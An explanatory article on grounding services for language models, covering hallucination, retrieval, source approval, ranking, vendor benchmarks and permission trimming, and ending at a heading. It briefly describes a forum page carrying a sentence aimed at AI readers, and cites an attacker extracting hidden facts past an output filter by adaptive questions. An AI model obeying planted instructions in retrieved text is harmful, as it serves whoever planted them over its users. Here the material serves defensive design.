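# Grounding services for language models: how evidence is retrieved, labelled, trusted and checked

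## What a grounding service is

A grounding service is software that looks things up for a language model. When someone asks a question, the service searches a set of public websites and private records for short passages relevant to it. It records the source of each passage and passes them all to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Organisations use these services because a language model on its own can't access this morning's news or a company's files, and because its fluent writing makes its mistakes hard to spot.

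### Language models and their errors

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers fit it to a very large body of writing by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. The finished model answers a question by extending the question's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

A language model's context window is the text that can influence its next token. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, whose window was two words long. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only "out of" to predict what comes next. It cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct, so across this sentence and the same sentence beginning with "He", it errs at least half the time. Current models have windows of many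 thousands of tokens, but a document can still affect the answer only if it was in the training text or someone puts it in the window. A grounding service puts documents in the window.

A language model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and its weights contain nothing from after it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news among the things a model therefore cannot answer questions about. The model usually answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, three times for a co-author's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

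Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which the model learns the general distribution of text. Suppose one uses the model as a judge of statements. Take a pile of them, half valid and half random errors, and count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong answers. Write err_IIV ("Is it valid?") for the share of the pile that this test misjudges, and err for the share of false statements among those the model generates. Then

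err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid answers and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at that threshold. Ordinary training tends to make δ small. For a birthday the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. What remains is that a model which cannot sort true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones, and at a rate at least about twice that of its sorting errors. For facts with no pattern behind them the authors give a more concrete rule. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

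This is true of the model after the first stage of training. A later stage could in principle teach it to say "I don't know", but often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If each error lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% confident. They add that search doesn't solve this, because the same scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds no answer.

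### Grounding and its neighbours

Grounding means basing a model's answer on documents retrieved for the question, not only on what the model learned in training. Google Cloud defines it as the ability to connect model output to verifiable sources of information. This definition is a little loose, because a link at the foot of an answer is also a connection of sorts. *INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter one. Given a claim φ and a collection of statements K, grounding is the task of finding a consistent subset Σ of K from which either φ or its negation follows.

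On this definition, Σ may need several members, none of which is sufficient alone. Models have handled that case badly. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sets of simple science facts and asked whether each set established a conclusion. It accepted 97% of the complete sets but recognised only 34% of the incomplete ones as incomplete, when random guessing would have scored 50%. Cheng and colleagues think the model filled the gaps from its own training. On a dataset of multi-step questions, it identified 84% of the incomplete sets but also rejected about half of the complete ones. Newer models may well do better.

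Putting documents in a model's context window does not guarantee a grounded answer. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) says that "Retrieval is not automatically grounding", because the documents may be stale, irrelevant, incomplete or hostile. Even when the documents are good, the model may rely on what it learned in training instead. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models asked whether a conclusion follows from a premise may go by whether the conclusion appeared in their training data.

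Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the best-known method of grounding. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term. They cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed a vector for each, a list of numbers arranged so that a question and a passage that answers it score highly together. For every question the system fetched the best-scoring passages, joined each one to the question, and had a model of 400 million parameters work out the probability of an answer. In the simpler of their two versions it then combined the results:

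p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) · p(answer | question, passage)

with the sum running over the handful of passages retrieved. A passage that matches the question well thus has more say in the answer.

In one experiment, Lewis and colleagues asked the same model who held 82 political offices, once with a Wikipedia index from December 2016 and once with an index from December 2018. All 82 offices had changed hands between those dates. With the matching index, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. It correctly named only 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index, and 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index. Lewis and colleagues concluded that one can update such a system by replacing its index, without retraining the model. The results also mean that when a fact has changed, an out-of-date index will almost always lead to an out-of-date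 answer.

The same paper reports a result that complicates any definition of grounding. On one set of questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Some of those correct answers may have come from clues in the passages. Others presumably came from the model's weights, which would make them correct but ungrounded.

Sources use "grounding" and "RAG" differently. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, calls RAG the architecture and grounding the product category that vendors have built on it. Google Cloud lists RAG over a customer's documents as one grounding option, alongside Google Search and Google Maps. It is simplest to treat grounding as the aim and RAG as one way to achieve it. Another way is to paste the right document into the conversation by hand.

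Fine-tuning, unlike grounding, trains the model further and changes its weights. Tang and colleagues point out that it requires access to those weights, which many vendors withhold, that its cost grows with the amount of data, and that it can damage abilities the model already had. It also provides no source passage for a reader who asks where a figure came from, and it is a poor way to keep up with a rate that changes every January.

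Ordinary web search returns a ranked list of pages. A person then opens them, checks whether they are outdated or selling something, and reads the relevant paragraph. A grounding service has to do much of that work before the text reaches the model. Grounding also differs from citation, which is a way of displaying sources. A grounded answer may have no footnotes, and footnotes don't guarantee that an answer is grounded, because a system can list sources it did not read, as PPC Land notes.

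### A mileage question

The following case and its figures are invented. On 10 March an employee asks her company's assistant how much the company pays per kilometre for a car trip she made on 3 March. Four items that the search can retrieve look relevant.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| A. Tax authority's page | Official rate per kilometre: 0.64 from 1 January, 0.60 before that |
| B. Company travel policy | Version 4, in force from 1 February, pays the official rate up to a cap of 0.62. Version 3, with a cap of 0.58, is still in the index |
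| C. Blog post | Repeats the old rate of 0.60 under a new date, 5 March |
| D. Forum page | Discusses mileage claims and contains a sentence addressed to AI systems |

The company pays the official rate or the cap, whichever is lower, using the figures in force on the day of the trip. Here that is min(0.64, 0.62) = 0.62. The policy contains the figure 0.62, but it isn't enough to establish the answer, because the company would owe her 0.60 if the official rate had stayed at 0.60. The answer requires both the public page and the private document, so it is a small instance of the problem that Cheng and colleagues describe.

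### From the question to the answer

The first step is deciding whether to search. PPC Land describes an earlier Google mechanism that scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for how much fresh web data would help, and searched if the score passed a threshold, 0.3 by default. A prompt asking for the price of a cryptocurrency scores high, while one asking for the chemical formula of water scores low. Google's newer models decide for themselves whether to search. Tang and colleagues warn that models' estimates of their own knowledge are unreliable, and describe a more reliable test, which asks the question in several wordings and searches if the answers disagree. For the mileage question, a simple rule that sends anything about company policy to the index would be enough.

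The service then prepares the search queries. The employee's sentence is a poor query because it asks two things at once, so the service splits it. It searches the public sources for the official rate per kilometre on 3 March, and the private sources for the travel policy in force on that date. Another technique in Tang and colleagues' survey has a model write a hypothetical answer and uses that as the query, on the theory that documents look more like answers than like questions. The risk here is that the invented answer may contain "0.60", which would make the blog post a better match.

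In retrieval, the service runs the queries against an index it built beforehand by splitting documents into passages. Keyword matching is safer for exact strings such as "version 4", while vector matching finds text that says the same thing in other words, and many systems combine them. If a careless split puts "0.64" in one passage and "from 1 January" in the next, the search may return a rate without its date, and changing the query can't fix the split.

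Retrieval usually returns too many candidates. Selection reorders them, drops the irrelevant ones and trims the rest, partly because models use a long context less well than a short one. In the mileage case, selection has to handle both versions of the policy. Their text is nearly identical, so their similarity scores will be too, but selection can tell them apart by date.

In labelling, the service attaches to each passage its origin, the dates for which it holds, and a trust label that governs what the model may use the passage for. The passage and this record together form an evidence packet. Trust labels must come from the service, because anyone who can edit a page can write "official and verified" at the top.

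The model then generates an answer with the question and the packets in its context window. A good answer would give 0.62, mention the official rate and the cap, and cite the source of each. Finally, a check compares every claim in the draft with the passage that is supposed to support it.

If the search found the tax page but missed the policy, the check should trigger another round. As Tang and colleagues note, a system that runs each step once cannot recover from a bad first query. Every extra round takes more time and money, though. They call a system "agentic" only if the model itself chooses during the run whether to search again, what to search for, and when to stop, which excludes a loop the designer fixed in advance, even one with many rounds.

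### What the wrong answers reveal

An assistant that answers 0.64 has found a correct, current figure from the tax authority but has not retrieved the company's policy, perhaps because it searched only the web or because its account lacked permission to read the file. A reader could not tell from the tax authority's page that the policy was missing.

The answer 0.58 comes from the right kind of document but the wrong version. Version 3 still has to stay in the index, with its dates attached, because it may be needed for other claims. If the employee also files a late claim for a trip on 20 January, before version 4 took effect, 0.58 is the correct answer.

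An answer of 0.60 comes from a stale rate, which the cap doesn't catch because 0.60 is below 0.62. The likely source is the blog post, which has the latest date in the table but the oldest information. But a model whose training ended before January could also produce 0.60 from its weights, without the blog post. An investigator can't tell which happened from the number alone and needs the record of what was in the context window. One error can also hide another. If an assistant takes the stale rate from the blog post and the cap from version 3, it answers 0.58. Replacing the old policy then changes the answer to 0.60, which is still wrong.

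The forum page adds no figure of its own. It is dangerous because the model may treat the sentence addressed to AI systems as an instruction.

### Who offers grounding services

As of late 2026, the large cloud companies all sell some form of grounding. Google Cloud offers grounding in its search engine, Maps, customers' own documents and outside search providers. In June 2026, Microsoft launched Web IQ, which it describes as a "grounding service for AI agents and assistants". Amazon's Bedrock platform includes Knowledge Bases, a managed service for retrieval over private documents. *Cloudflare AI Search* (Duarte, Teles and Wang) presents a narrower product, still in beta, that searches a customer's own files and websites. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that the product can now index a site that publishes no list of its pages. Specialist firms include Perplexity and Parallel, which Cloudflare's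 *Web Search* documentation names as companies whose product is search, and Brave, which sells grounding through its own search interface. Few organisations can afford to index the whole web, so much of this market depends on a small number of indexes.

"Evidence packet" is a descriptive term that no standard defines, and vendors' formats differ. Microsoft uses the term "structured evidence objects". Google's current responses mark the span of the answer that each web address supports, and Cloudflare tags each passage with the index it came from. According to PPC Land, Microsoft's older Grounding with Bing Search gives developers citations and a link to the search but not the retrieved text, so customers must open the page to compare the answer with its evidence.

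## Finding passages in approved public sources

To answer the public half of the mileage question, the service needs the tax authority's rate for 3 March. A search engine can find thousands of pages about mileage rates, including the blog post with the old figure and the forum page with its message to AI systems. Before any search begins, the organisation that runs the service (its operator) must decide which pages the service may use.

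### What an operator can approve

An operator approves a source by allowing the service to use it. Approval determines only where the service looks, so a page from an approved source can still be wrong. Operators can approve anything from the whole web to a single page, but the narrower the approval, the more questions the service can't answer.

At the broadest level, the operator accepts the whole web apart from some exclusions. Linkup, a search vendor, blocks malware, phishing and spyware by default. It also restricts other categories, including pages related to hacking or drugs and pages with "unreliable information patterns", and favours pages that its quality model scores highly. Coverage suffers only for questions close to the restricted topics, such as when a pharmacist asks about drug interactions or a security team asks about a new attack. A filter like this probably wouldn't exclude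 the mileage blog, which is harmless and respectable but has an old number.

A list of allowed domains restricts the service to domains the operator has named. If the list contains only the tax authority's domain, the search excludes the blog post and the forum page, and the mileage question becomes much easier. But it also excludes every good source that nobody thought to add. If the employee next asks about motorway tolls abroad, the search will return nothing, and the model may answer from its training instead. It helps to tell the model that the search covered only one domain, since an empty result from one domain is no evidence about tolls.

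An operator can also approve publishers by name and keep a record of the web addresses each one uses. This works better when a ministry has five websites or moves to a new one. But someone has to maintain the record, and the publishers in it tend to be large. A local council or a retired expert with the best page on a subject probably won't be included.

Licensed collections can add text that an ordinary crawler can't reach, such as articles behind a paywall. Microsoft runs a marketplace where publishers license their work to AI companies, and the first participants included the Associated Press, Condé Nast and USA Today Co. In Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its 'click-to-sign' publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar explains that a publisher sometimes lacks the rights to part of an article, such as an image it licensed from someone else, and has to clean up the article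 before licensing it. So a licensed article may arrive with pieces missing. A service that searches only the collection also misses every publisher that hasn't signed up.

The narrowest option is to approve single documents after someone has read them. The operator then has to decide whether to approve the address or the text. An approved address can later show new text that nobody has read. Approving only the text prevents this, but when the tax authority publishes a new mileage rate, the service has to keep using last year's page until someone reads and approves the new one. Approving the address seems more sensible for a mileage rate, but for a guideline on drug doses it might be worth the delay to approve the text.

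### Where a list of domains goes wrong

Suppose the tax authority lets visitors comment on its pages, and one visitor has written "I always claim 0.70 and nobody has objected". The comment is on the authority's domain, so it passes a check against a list of approved domains. A reader can tell from the page layout that it is a comment, but the layout is lost when the service extracts the comment as a passage. The operator approved the domain because of the people who write for it, so the approval should cover only text that those people wrote or checked. The service can remove comments when it splits pages into passages. If the comments have separate addresses from the articles, it can exclude those addresses instead.

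Domain names can also change hands. If a motoring association on the list lets its registration lapse, a company selling dubious tax advice could buy the name and inherit the association's approval. The operator therefore needs to record whom it approved and when it last checked, and to suspend the entry if the registered owner changes or the content changes abruptly. Giving the approval a start date and an end date excludes the new owner's pages but keeps any pages in the index that the association published while it owned the name. Deleting the domain from the list would exclude those older pages too.

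A list of approved addresses cannot filter out unreliable information that a reputable site repeats. Suppose a newspaper article on commuting costs takes the figure of 0.60 from the blog. The blog's figure gets in even though the operator approved the newspaper and not the blog. The problem is worse if a second newspaper copies the first, because the model then receives two respectable sources that agree, though both rely on one outdated blog post. The best defence at this stage is to make approval depend on the subject, so that the newspaper is approved for news and only the tax authority for tax rates. Microsoft uses a softer version of this for health questions, ranking health sources it considers credible above forums and blogs in its search.

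### Searching for the rate

Once the service has split the employee's question in two, the public part might read "official rate per kilometre, private car, in force on 3 March". A subquery has to make sense without the rest of the conversation. If it omits the date, the search engine has no basis for ranking the January rate above any other. A subquery sent to an outside search provider also leaves the organisation's network, so it shouldn't mention the employee's name or the client she drove to see.

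Keyword search scores a passage by the query words in it. The standard formula, BM25, adds up one term for each query word t:

score = Σ idf(t) · f · (k + 1) / (f + k · (1 − b + b · L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length divided by the average length, and idf(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constants k and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes its weight to the score. A word that occurs ten times contributes 1.96 times its weight, and the contribution stays below 2.2 times the weight however often the word is repeated. Repeating "kilometre" in every sentence therefore raises the blog's score only a little.

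Embedding search (called vector matching in the previous section) instead ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between each passage's vector and the query's. It handles exact strings poorly, including numbers and dates. For example, "The rate is 0.60" and "the rate is 0.64" are almost the same sentence, so they get almost the same vector. Comparing a query with every vector in a web index would take too long, so large systems search for approximate nearest neighbours and may miss a few close matches.

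The service now has two ranked lists and needs one. It can't sensibly add the scores, because a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit and a cosine never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common solution, ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

The sum runs over the lists in which the passage appears. Suppose the two searches rank the blog post and the tax authority's page like this:

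| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.03202 |
| Tax authority's page | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.03226 |

The tax authority's page ranks first in the combined list, although neither search put it first. This result depends on the constant, which is 60 here. If it were 2, the two passages would tie, and if it were smaller, the blog post would rank first. A large constant reduces the difference between first and fourth place, so ranking well in both lists counts for more than ranking first in one.

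With this scoring, a passage that comes 61st in both lists scores 0.01653 and beats one that comes first in one list but doesn't appear in the other, which scores 1/61, or 0.01639. This can hurt a search for the number of a particular tax form, where keyword search may find exactly the right page and embedding search may miss it. For similar reasons, fusing the lists for two different subqueries is a mistake, because a page that is vaguely about both company travel and tax rates would rise above the pages that answer one part properly. Fusing results from two search products that rely on the same index also does little good, since they will tend to agree whether or not they are right.

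Reranking corrects some of this. An embedding model computes each passage's vector before anyone has asked the question. A reranker is a model that processes the question and one passage together, so it can detect that "from 1 January" covers a trip on 3 March. It has to run once for each passage, so services usually apply it only to the top few dozen candidates. It can't recover the tax authority's page if that page isn't among them.

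The last step is choosing how many passages to keep. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of search results given to models answering short factual questions. GPT-4o was right 76.8% of the time with two results, 82.2% with four, 84.8% with ten and 83.2% with fifteen. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with six. Most of the improvement came by the fourth or sixth result, and the later differences are small enough that they may be noise. It also makes sense to remove near-duplicates before counting, since many of the results may be copies of the same press release.

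### Microsoft Web IQ

Microsoft's Web IQ runs this sort of process over Bing's index of the web. Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo Scout Slighted By Microsoft Scout?* (2026) quotes Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's president of search, as saying that an embedding model called Harrier helps with the matching. Microsoft extended its DiskANN system to search the vectors quickly. DiskANN keeps the vectors on disk, so it doesn't need enough memory to hold them all. Other models then rank the results and select passages from them.

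*Web search for your agents with Microsoft Web IQ* (Baeke, 2026) describes a service that returns up to 50 pages per search, each with the passages that best match the query, up to 3,000 characters per page. Longer extracts and full pages need special permission from Microsoft. A developer can use the query to restrict a search to one site or exclude a site. A separate function fetches a single page by its address and can crawl it immediately if it isn't in the index. The developer's own model then writes the answer.

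Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (2026), published on 17 November for the company's Ignite conference, announced scopes, a more convenient way to control sources. A scope is a named list of sources to include or exclude, and it costs nothing extra. A customer could make one for tax questions that includes the tax authority, and another for market news. Scopes don't solve the problems of the expired domain or the copied figure, because a person still has to choose the sources and keep the list up to date.

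The same release made Auto the default way to call Web IQ. A developer sends it a whole question, such as Microsoft's example, "What is the latest price of crude and what is driving it?" Auto chooses among web pages, news, images, video, local information and weather, and returns passages with citations. After each round of searching, Auto Advanced also checks whether the evidence is sufficient, rewrites the query to fill any gaps, and searches again. Baeke wrote ten days before this release that Web IQ contains no language model. That may no longer be quite true, since systems usually use a language model to judge evidence and rewrite queries.

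The loop is cheap. Microsoft charges $7 for a thousand web searches, $8 for a thousand calls to Auto and $9 for a thousand to Auto Advanced. A developer whose own agent makes three web searches per question pays $21 per thousand questions, and also pays for the model to read each batch of results. In return for the lower price, the developer lets Microsoft decide when the evidence is good enough. This could go wrong with the mileage question if Auto Advanced receives all of it. Auto Advanced may correctly determine that the tax rate isn't sufficient, then search the web for a travel policy until it finds one from a different company. It is safer to split the question first and send only the public part. Scopes, which customers need if they want Auto to respect an approved list, were still a preview feature there in November, though generally available for web and news search.

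Premium content covers the licensed level of approval. Customers can use Microsoft's catalogue of publishers, or bring a licence they already have if the publisher agrees to deliver the material through Web IQ. Licensed and web passages come back in a single ranking. At first, customers can bring only long-form text with a web address, so a company that licenses a database of exchange rates would have to connect it some other way.

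### How good is it?

Most of the evidence about Web IQ's performance comes from Microsoft. For the June announcement, it sampled 3,000 queries from global production traffic and compared services by "grounding satisfaction", its own measure of whether the results are complete, fresh and authoritative enough for what the user wanted. Each service returned ten results of up to 10,000 characters or the equivalent. Microsoft reports that Web IQ consistently scored higher than its competitors. However, Microsoft chose both the measure and the queries, and it doesn't say in the announcement who or what judged the results. The test also allowed more than three times as much text per result as an ordinary customer gets.

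To measure speed, Microsoft sent queries from machines in five data centres in the United States, northern Europe and South Korea, using each query only once so that no service could answer from a stored copy. It reports that 95% of Web IQ's responses arrived within 165 milliseconds, nearly 2.5 times as fast as the next best service. The data centres appear to belong to Microsoft's own cloud, which may have given Web IQ a shorter route. By late November Microsoft was claiming a time of 154 milliseconds, twice as fast as the nearest rival. If the set of rivals was unchanged, the nearest rival's time would have fallen from about 400 milliseconds to about 300.

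Microsoft also ran its query set with 10, 15 and 20 results of 3,000 to 20,000 characters, to measure how much text each service needs to reach a given quality. It now claims quality comparable to its competitors' with roughly half the tokens.

There is little independent evidence. Baeke's Web IQ searches from Belgium took 160 to 430 milliseconds, and he found it the fastest grounding option he had tried "by a wide margin". That fits Microsoft's claim, but he gives no timings for the other options and didn't test quality.

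Aboah Boateng and colleagues compared search providers, though not Web IQ. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on short factual questions was 85.3% using results from BrightData and 66.9% using results from Exa. On questions about recent facts, accuracy was within half a point across the four providers tested with that model. These results are a reason to be careful with any single ranking, and a buyer would learn more by running a few hundred of its own questions through each service.

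### Search as a separate layer

Many model vendors offer built-in search. The developer switches it on, and the vendor picks the search engine, the number of results and how they enter the context window. Aboah Boateng and colleagues at the delivery company DoorDash argue against leaving these choices to the model vendor. They built a gateway between the company's applications and several search providers. Any model can call it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools.

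When a query arrives, the gateway looks for stored results for the same query and returns them if it has them. Otherwise it compares the query's embedding with those of earlier queries. If the cosine similarity of the closest match reaches a set threshold, it returns the stored results for that match. If both checks fail, it calls an outside provider, and if that provider is down or finds nothing, it tries the next on a list. The gateway converts all results to one format, with the web address beside each snippet. Stored results expire after a time that depends on the provider and the subject.

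They tested it with five models from 2024 and 2025. Each cell in this table gives the accuracy and the search cost per thousand queries. The first two rows are averages over the five models, and the last two are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on DoorDash's own task of working out what a shopper is looking for.

| Test | No search | Vendor's search | Gateway, BrightData | Gateway, Serper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
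| Short factual questions (1,000) | 30.8% | 87.7%, $20.00 | 86.1%, $1.80 | 83.3%, $0.67 |
| Recent facts (500) | 56.4% | 72.6%, $20.00 | 68.0%, $1.86 | 67.3%, $0.66 |
| Retail queries (7,988) | 91.1% | 93.4%, $7.90 | 93.8%, $0.24 | 93.9%, $0.11 |
| Rare queries, synthetic (2,335) | 83.1% | 87.6%, $10.37 | 86.6%, $0.39 | 87.8%, $0.15 |

Almost all of the savings come from using a cheaper provider. On retail queries, switching to Serper cut the cost by a factor of 58.7, and reusing stored results cut it by a further factor of 1.22. When the researchers ran the same 500 questions twice, the second run found stored results 99.4% of the time, and the average response time fell from 4.6 seconds to 1.5. But few real workloads repeat exactly, and the first run found a match for only 6.2% of the questions. The retail result is also weak evidence that the cheaper provider is as good, because the model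 was right 91.1% of the time without any search, so the choice of provider could have little effect on accuracy.

They found another advantage, which matters when another program has to read the answer. They told the models to give only the answer to questions that need facts from several documents. But in one run with its vendor's search switched on, Claude Sonnet 4 began 78.1% of its answers with "Based on the search results..." Of the answers that failed an exact comparison, 62.3% contained the right answer. The researchers present this as a risk of built-in search and don't claim that it always happens.

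The vendors' own search beat the gateway on recent facts for all five models, by an average of more than four points. That is a serious weakness in a grounding service, since people often need one for recent facts. BrightData, the more accurate gateway option, was also slower than the vendors' search for every model on the short factual questions. With GPT-4o, the median answer took 3.9 seconds through BrightData and 2.7 with the vendor's search, and the slowest 5% took more than 9.6 seconds, compared with 4.5. Neither approach made much difference on questions that need several documents. GPT-4o gave exactly the expected answer 38.1% of the time without search, 37.6% with its vendor's search and 37.4% through BrightData. The researchers suspect that such questions need repeated rounds of searching and planning, which Auto Advanced is supposed to provide.

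The study also has limitations. DoorDash built the system it was testing, and another language model graded the first two tests, although in a check, all three graders agreed on about 98% of answers. Prices and models have changed since the study.

For approved sources, the strongest argument for a separate gateway is that the operator can write its list once and apply it to every model, including any it adopts later. The operator can also log which pages the model received, subject to the provider's terms. But the gateway itself has to check the address of every result against the list. If it relies on the search provider's filter, and the backup provider has no such filter, a brief failure will let in results from any site without anyone noticing.

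Reusing results for similar queries is also risky. "Rate per kilometre on 3 March" and "rate per kilometre on 3 December" have very similar embeddings, so the gateway might return evidence for the wrong date. An expiry time doesn't prevent this if someone asked the other question a minute ago. The gateway could require dates and numbers to match exactly before it reuses a result, though it would then reuse fewer results.

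A separate layer still leaves the company dependent on its search provider. Baeke complains that after Microsoft retired its old Bing search interface, the replacements worked only with agents on Microsoft's own platform. Web IQ works with any model, but its terms forbid customers from storing results except in a user's chat history or internal work. A gateway that used Web IQ would therefore have to give up most of its caching. Under the terms in force in September, Microsoft could also refuse customers access because of how they planned to use the service.

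On balance, a separate layer makes sense for an organisation that has to control its sources or uses several models. It is probably not worth the trouble for one that uses a single assistant, mostly for questions about the news.

### What publishers allow

An operator's approval isn't enough to make a page available, because the publisher may also restrict its use. The oldest control is robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. It works only with crawlers whose owners choose to follow it. Microsoft states that Web IQ identifies its crawlers and respects these files. A publisher who fears losing visitors to AI answers might want to appear in ordinary search results but not as evidence for a model, and robots.txt alone is poorly suited to making that distinction. Microsoft also offers publishers permissions specific to AI grounding, and claims to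 be the only company that does.

Publishers can make better decisions if they can see how AI systems use their pages. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Web IQ Gives AI Agents Bing Grounding APIs* reports that Bing began showing site owners data on AI citations in February 2026, and in March showed them which queries led to which pages. Kolar told Digiday that publishers in Microsoft's marketplace want to be paid for their articles and to know how AI systems use them. Microsoft is also working on common standards for AI access with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical rules.

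When a publisher refuses access, the effect on the answer depends on which sources the operator allows. Suppose the tax authority blocked the search provider's crawler. A service limited to the tax authority's domain would find nothing, and the operator would soon notice and could ask for access or enter the rate by hand. A service allowed to use the whole web would still find many pages about mileage, perhaps with the blog post at the top, and would answer 0.60.

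## Retrieving private knowledge within permissions

The private half of the mileage answer is in the company's travel policy, which is in the same document store as salary reviews, client contracts and board papers. The employee is allowed to read the policy but not the salary reviews. Permission trimming removes from her results every document she isn't allowed to read.

Trimming has to happen before the passages reach the model, because filtering the answer afterwards doesn't work well. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems, includes an experiment with a filter that deleted text matching a protected document from the answer. The filter eliminated long word-for-word quotations. But a simulated attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, an open model,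 presumably because the model had paraphrased them.

### Copying permissions into the index

To make private documents searchable, a program called an indexer copies each file from the document store into the index, along with its access control list, which names the users and groups who may read the file. In SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, a file normally inherits its permissions from its folder, which inherits them from the library and site above it. Microsoft's indexer works out each file's combined permissions and stores them in the index.

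When the employee asks a question, the service looks up her identifier u and the set of groups she belongs to, G(u). It keeps a passage p, whose access list is A(p), only if

({u} ∪ G(u)) ∩ A(p) ≠ ∅

The list must include her or one of her groups. Every passage needs its own copy of the list, because the search engine filters passages, not files. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) recommends filling the lists with permanent ID numbers. Email addresses are riskier, since a company may give a departed employee's address to someone new.

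*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested retrieval from an assistant's long-term memory rather than a company's files. Without permission trimming, 82% of 100,000 contexts contained at least one forbidden item. When the system checked permissions before ranking, none did. It also found more of what the person was allowed to see, raising the share of relevant items in the top five by about 30 percentage points, probably because forbidden items no longer took up places.

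Some systems fetch the best passages first and check permissions afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites one study in which this order exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries, and another in which filtering inside the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. But in the memory experiment, late filtering kept all forbidden text from the model, so the order alone can't explain the 86.1%. Checking late is probably safe only if no other component, such as an outside company's reranker, receives the passages first.

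Late filtering can also lose results. If the service fetches 20 passages about travel budgets and all 20 come from board papers, the employee gets nothing, even if the 21st passage is from her own team's budget. This problem couldn't occur in the memory experiment, because the system fetched 20 items and only eight were distracting.

The survey's examples are discouraging for anyone who wants a language model to judge who should see what, an approach that is most tempting where the access lists are a mess. A model that filtered passages by the user's role scored 0.89 on F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter for confidential material caught only 74% of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

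### Checking permissions at the source

A service can avoid copying permissions by sending the query to the document store with the employee's credentials. The store then searches its files under its current permissions. Microsoft recommends this for companies that need SharePoint's full permission rules, because the permissions its indexer copies are incomplete. For example, the indexer doesn't support links that give access to everyone in the organisation. If the company shared the travel policy only through such a link, every employee could open it, but the assistant presumably wouldn't find it and would answer 0.64.

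Live checking is slower, however, and the service can't find anything while the store is down. It also depends on the store's own search engine, which may be worse than the service's. Microsoft says that Work IQ, which searches an employee's mail, chats, files and meetings live, can take 40 to 60 seconds or more to respond.

Amazon combines the two methods. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, its managed knowledge base first filters documents by the permissions it copied during the last crawl, then checks the remaining ones live against SharePoint. Permission changes usually reach the live check within about two minutes. The live check can only remove documents, so it can't restore a file that the copied permissions wrongly excluded.

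### An employee who changed department yesterday

Suppose the employee moved from sales to engineering on 9 March. On 10 March, after her mileage question, she asks how much is left in her team's travel budget. Sales has 4,100 left and engineering has 9,300. Each department keeps its budget in its own folder, and the files inherit the folder's permissions. The mileage answer is still 0.62, because everyone in the company may read the travel policy.

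The result depends on how the company moved her. If the folders list the groups "Sales" and "Engineering", an administrator only has to change her group, not the lists on the files. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* states that the service fetches group membership when the query arrives, so her access should be correct almost at once. But Microsoft's overview of document-level access states that changes in group membership take effect only after synchronisation. A company that relies on groups should use a real transfer to test how soon access changes.

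If the folders list people by name, the administrator removes her from the sales folder and adds her to the engineering folder. Microsoft's indexer automatically picks up changes to a file that has its own permissions, but not changes that a file inherits from its folder. Until someone orders a resynchronisation, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Sales budget | Engineering budget |
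|---|---|---|
| Copied permissions | Still visible | Missing |
| Live check at the source | Hidden | Visible |
| Copied permissions, then live check | Hidden | Missing until the next crawl |

With copied permissions, the assistant answers 4,100, which discloses another department's budget and is also the wrong answer to her question. When someone edits a file, the indexer works out the file's permissions again. This soon corrects the error for a file that is updated weekly, but an old contract that nobody edits may stay visible to her indefinitely.

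With both checks, the assistant finds neither budget. That is safer, but she may conclude that engineering has no travel budget. Copied permissions are much faster and good enough for policies the whole company may read, but a live check is probably worth the wait for salaries or legal disputes.

### Whose identity goes with the query

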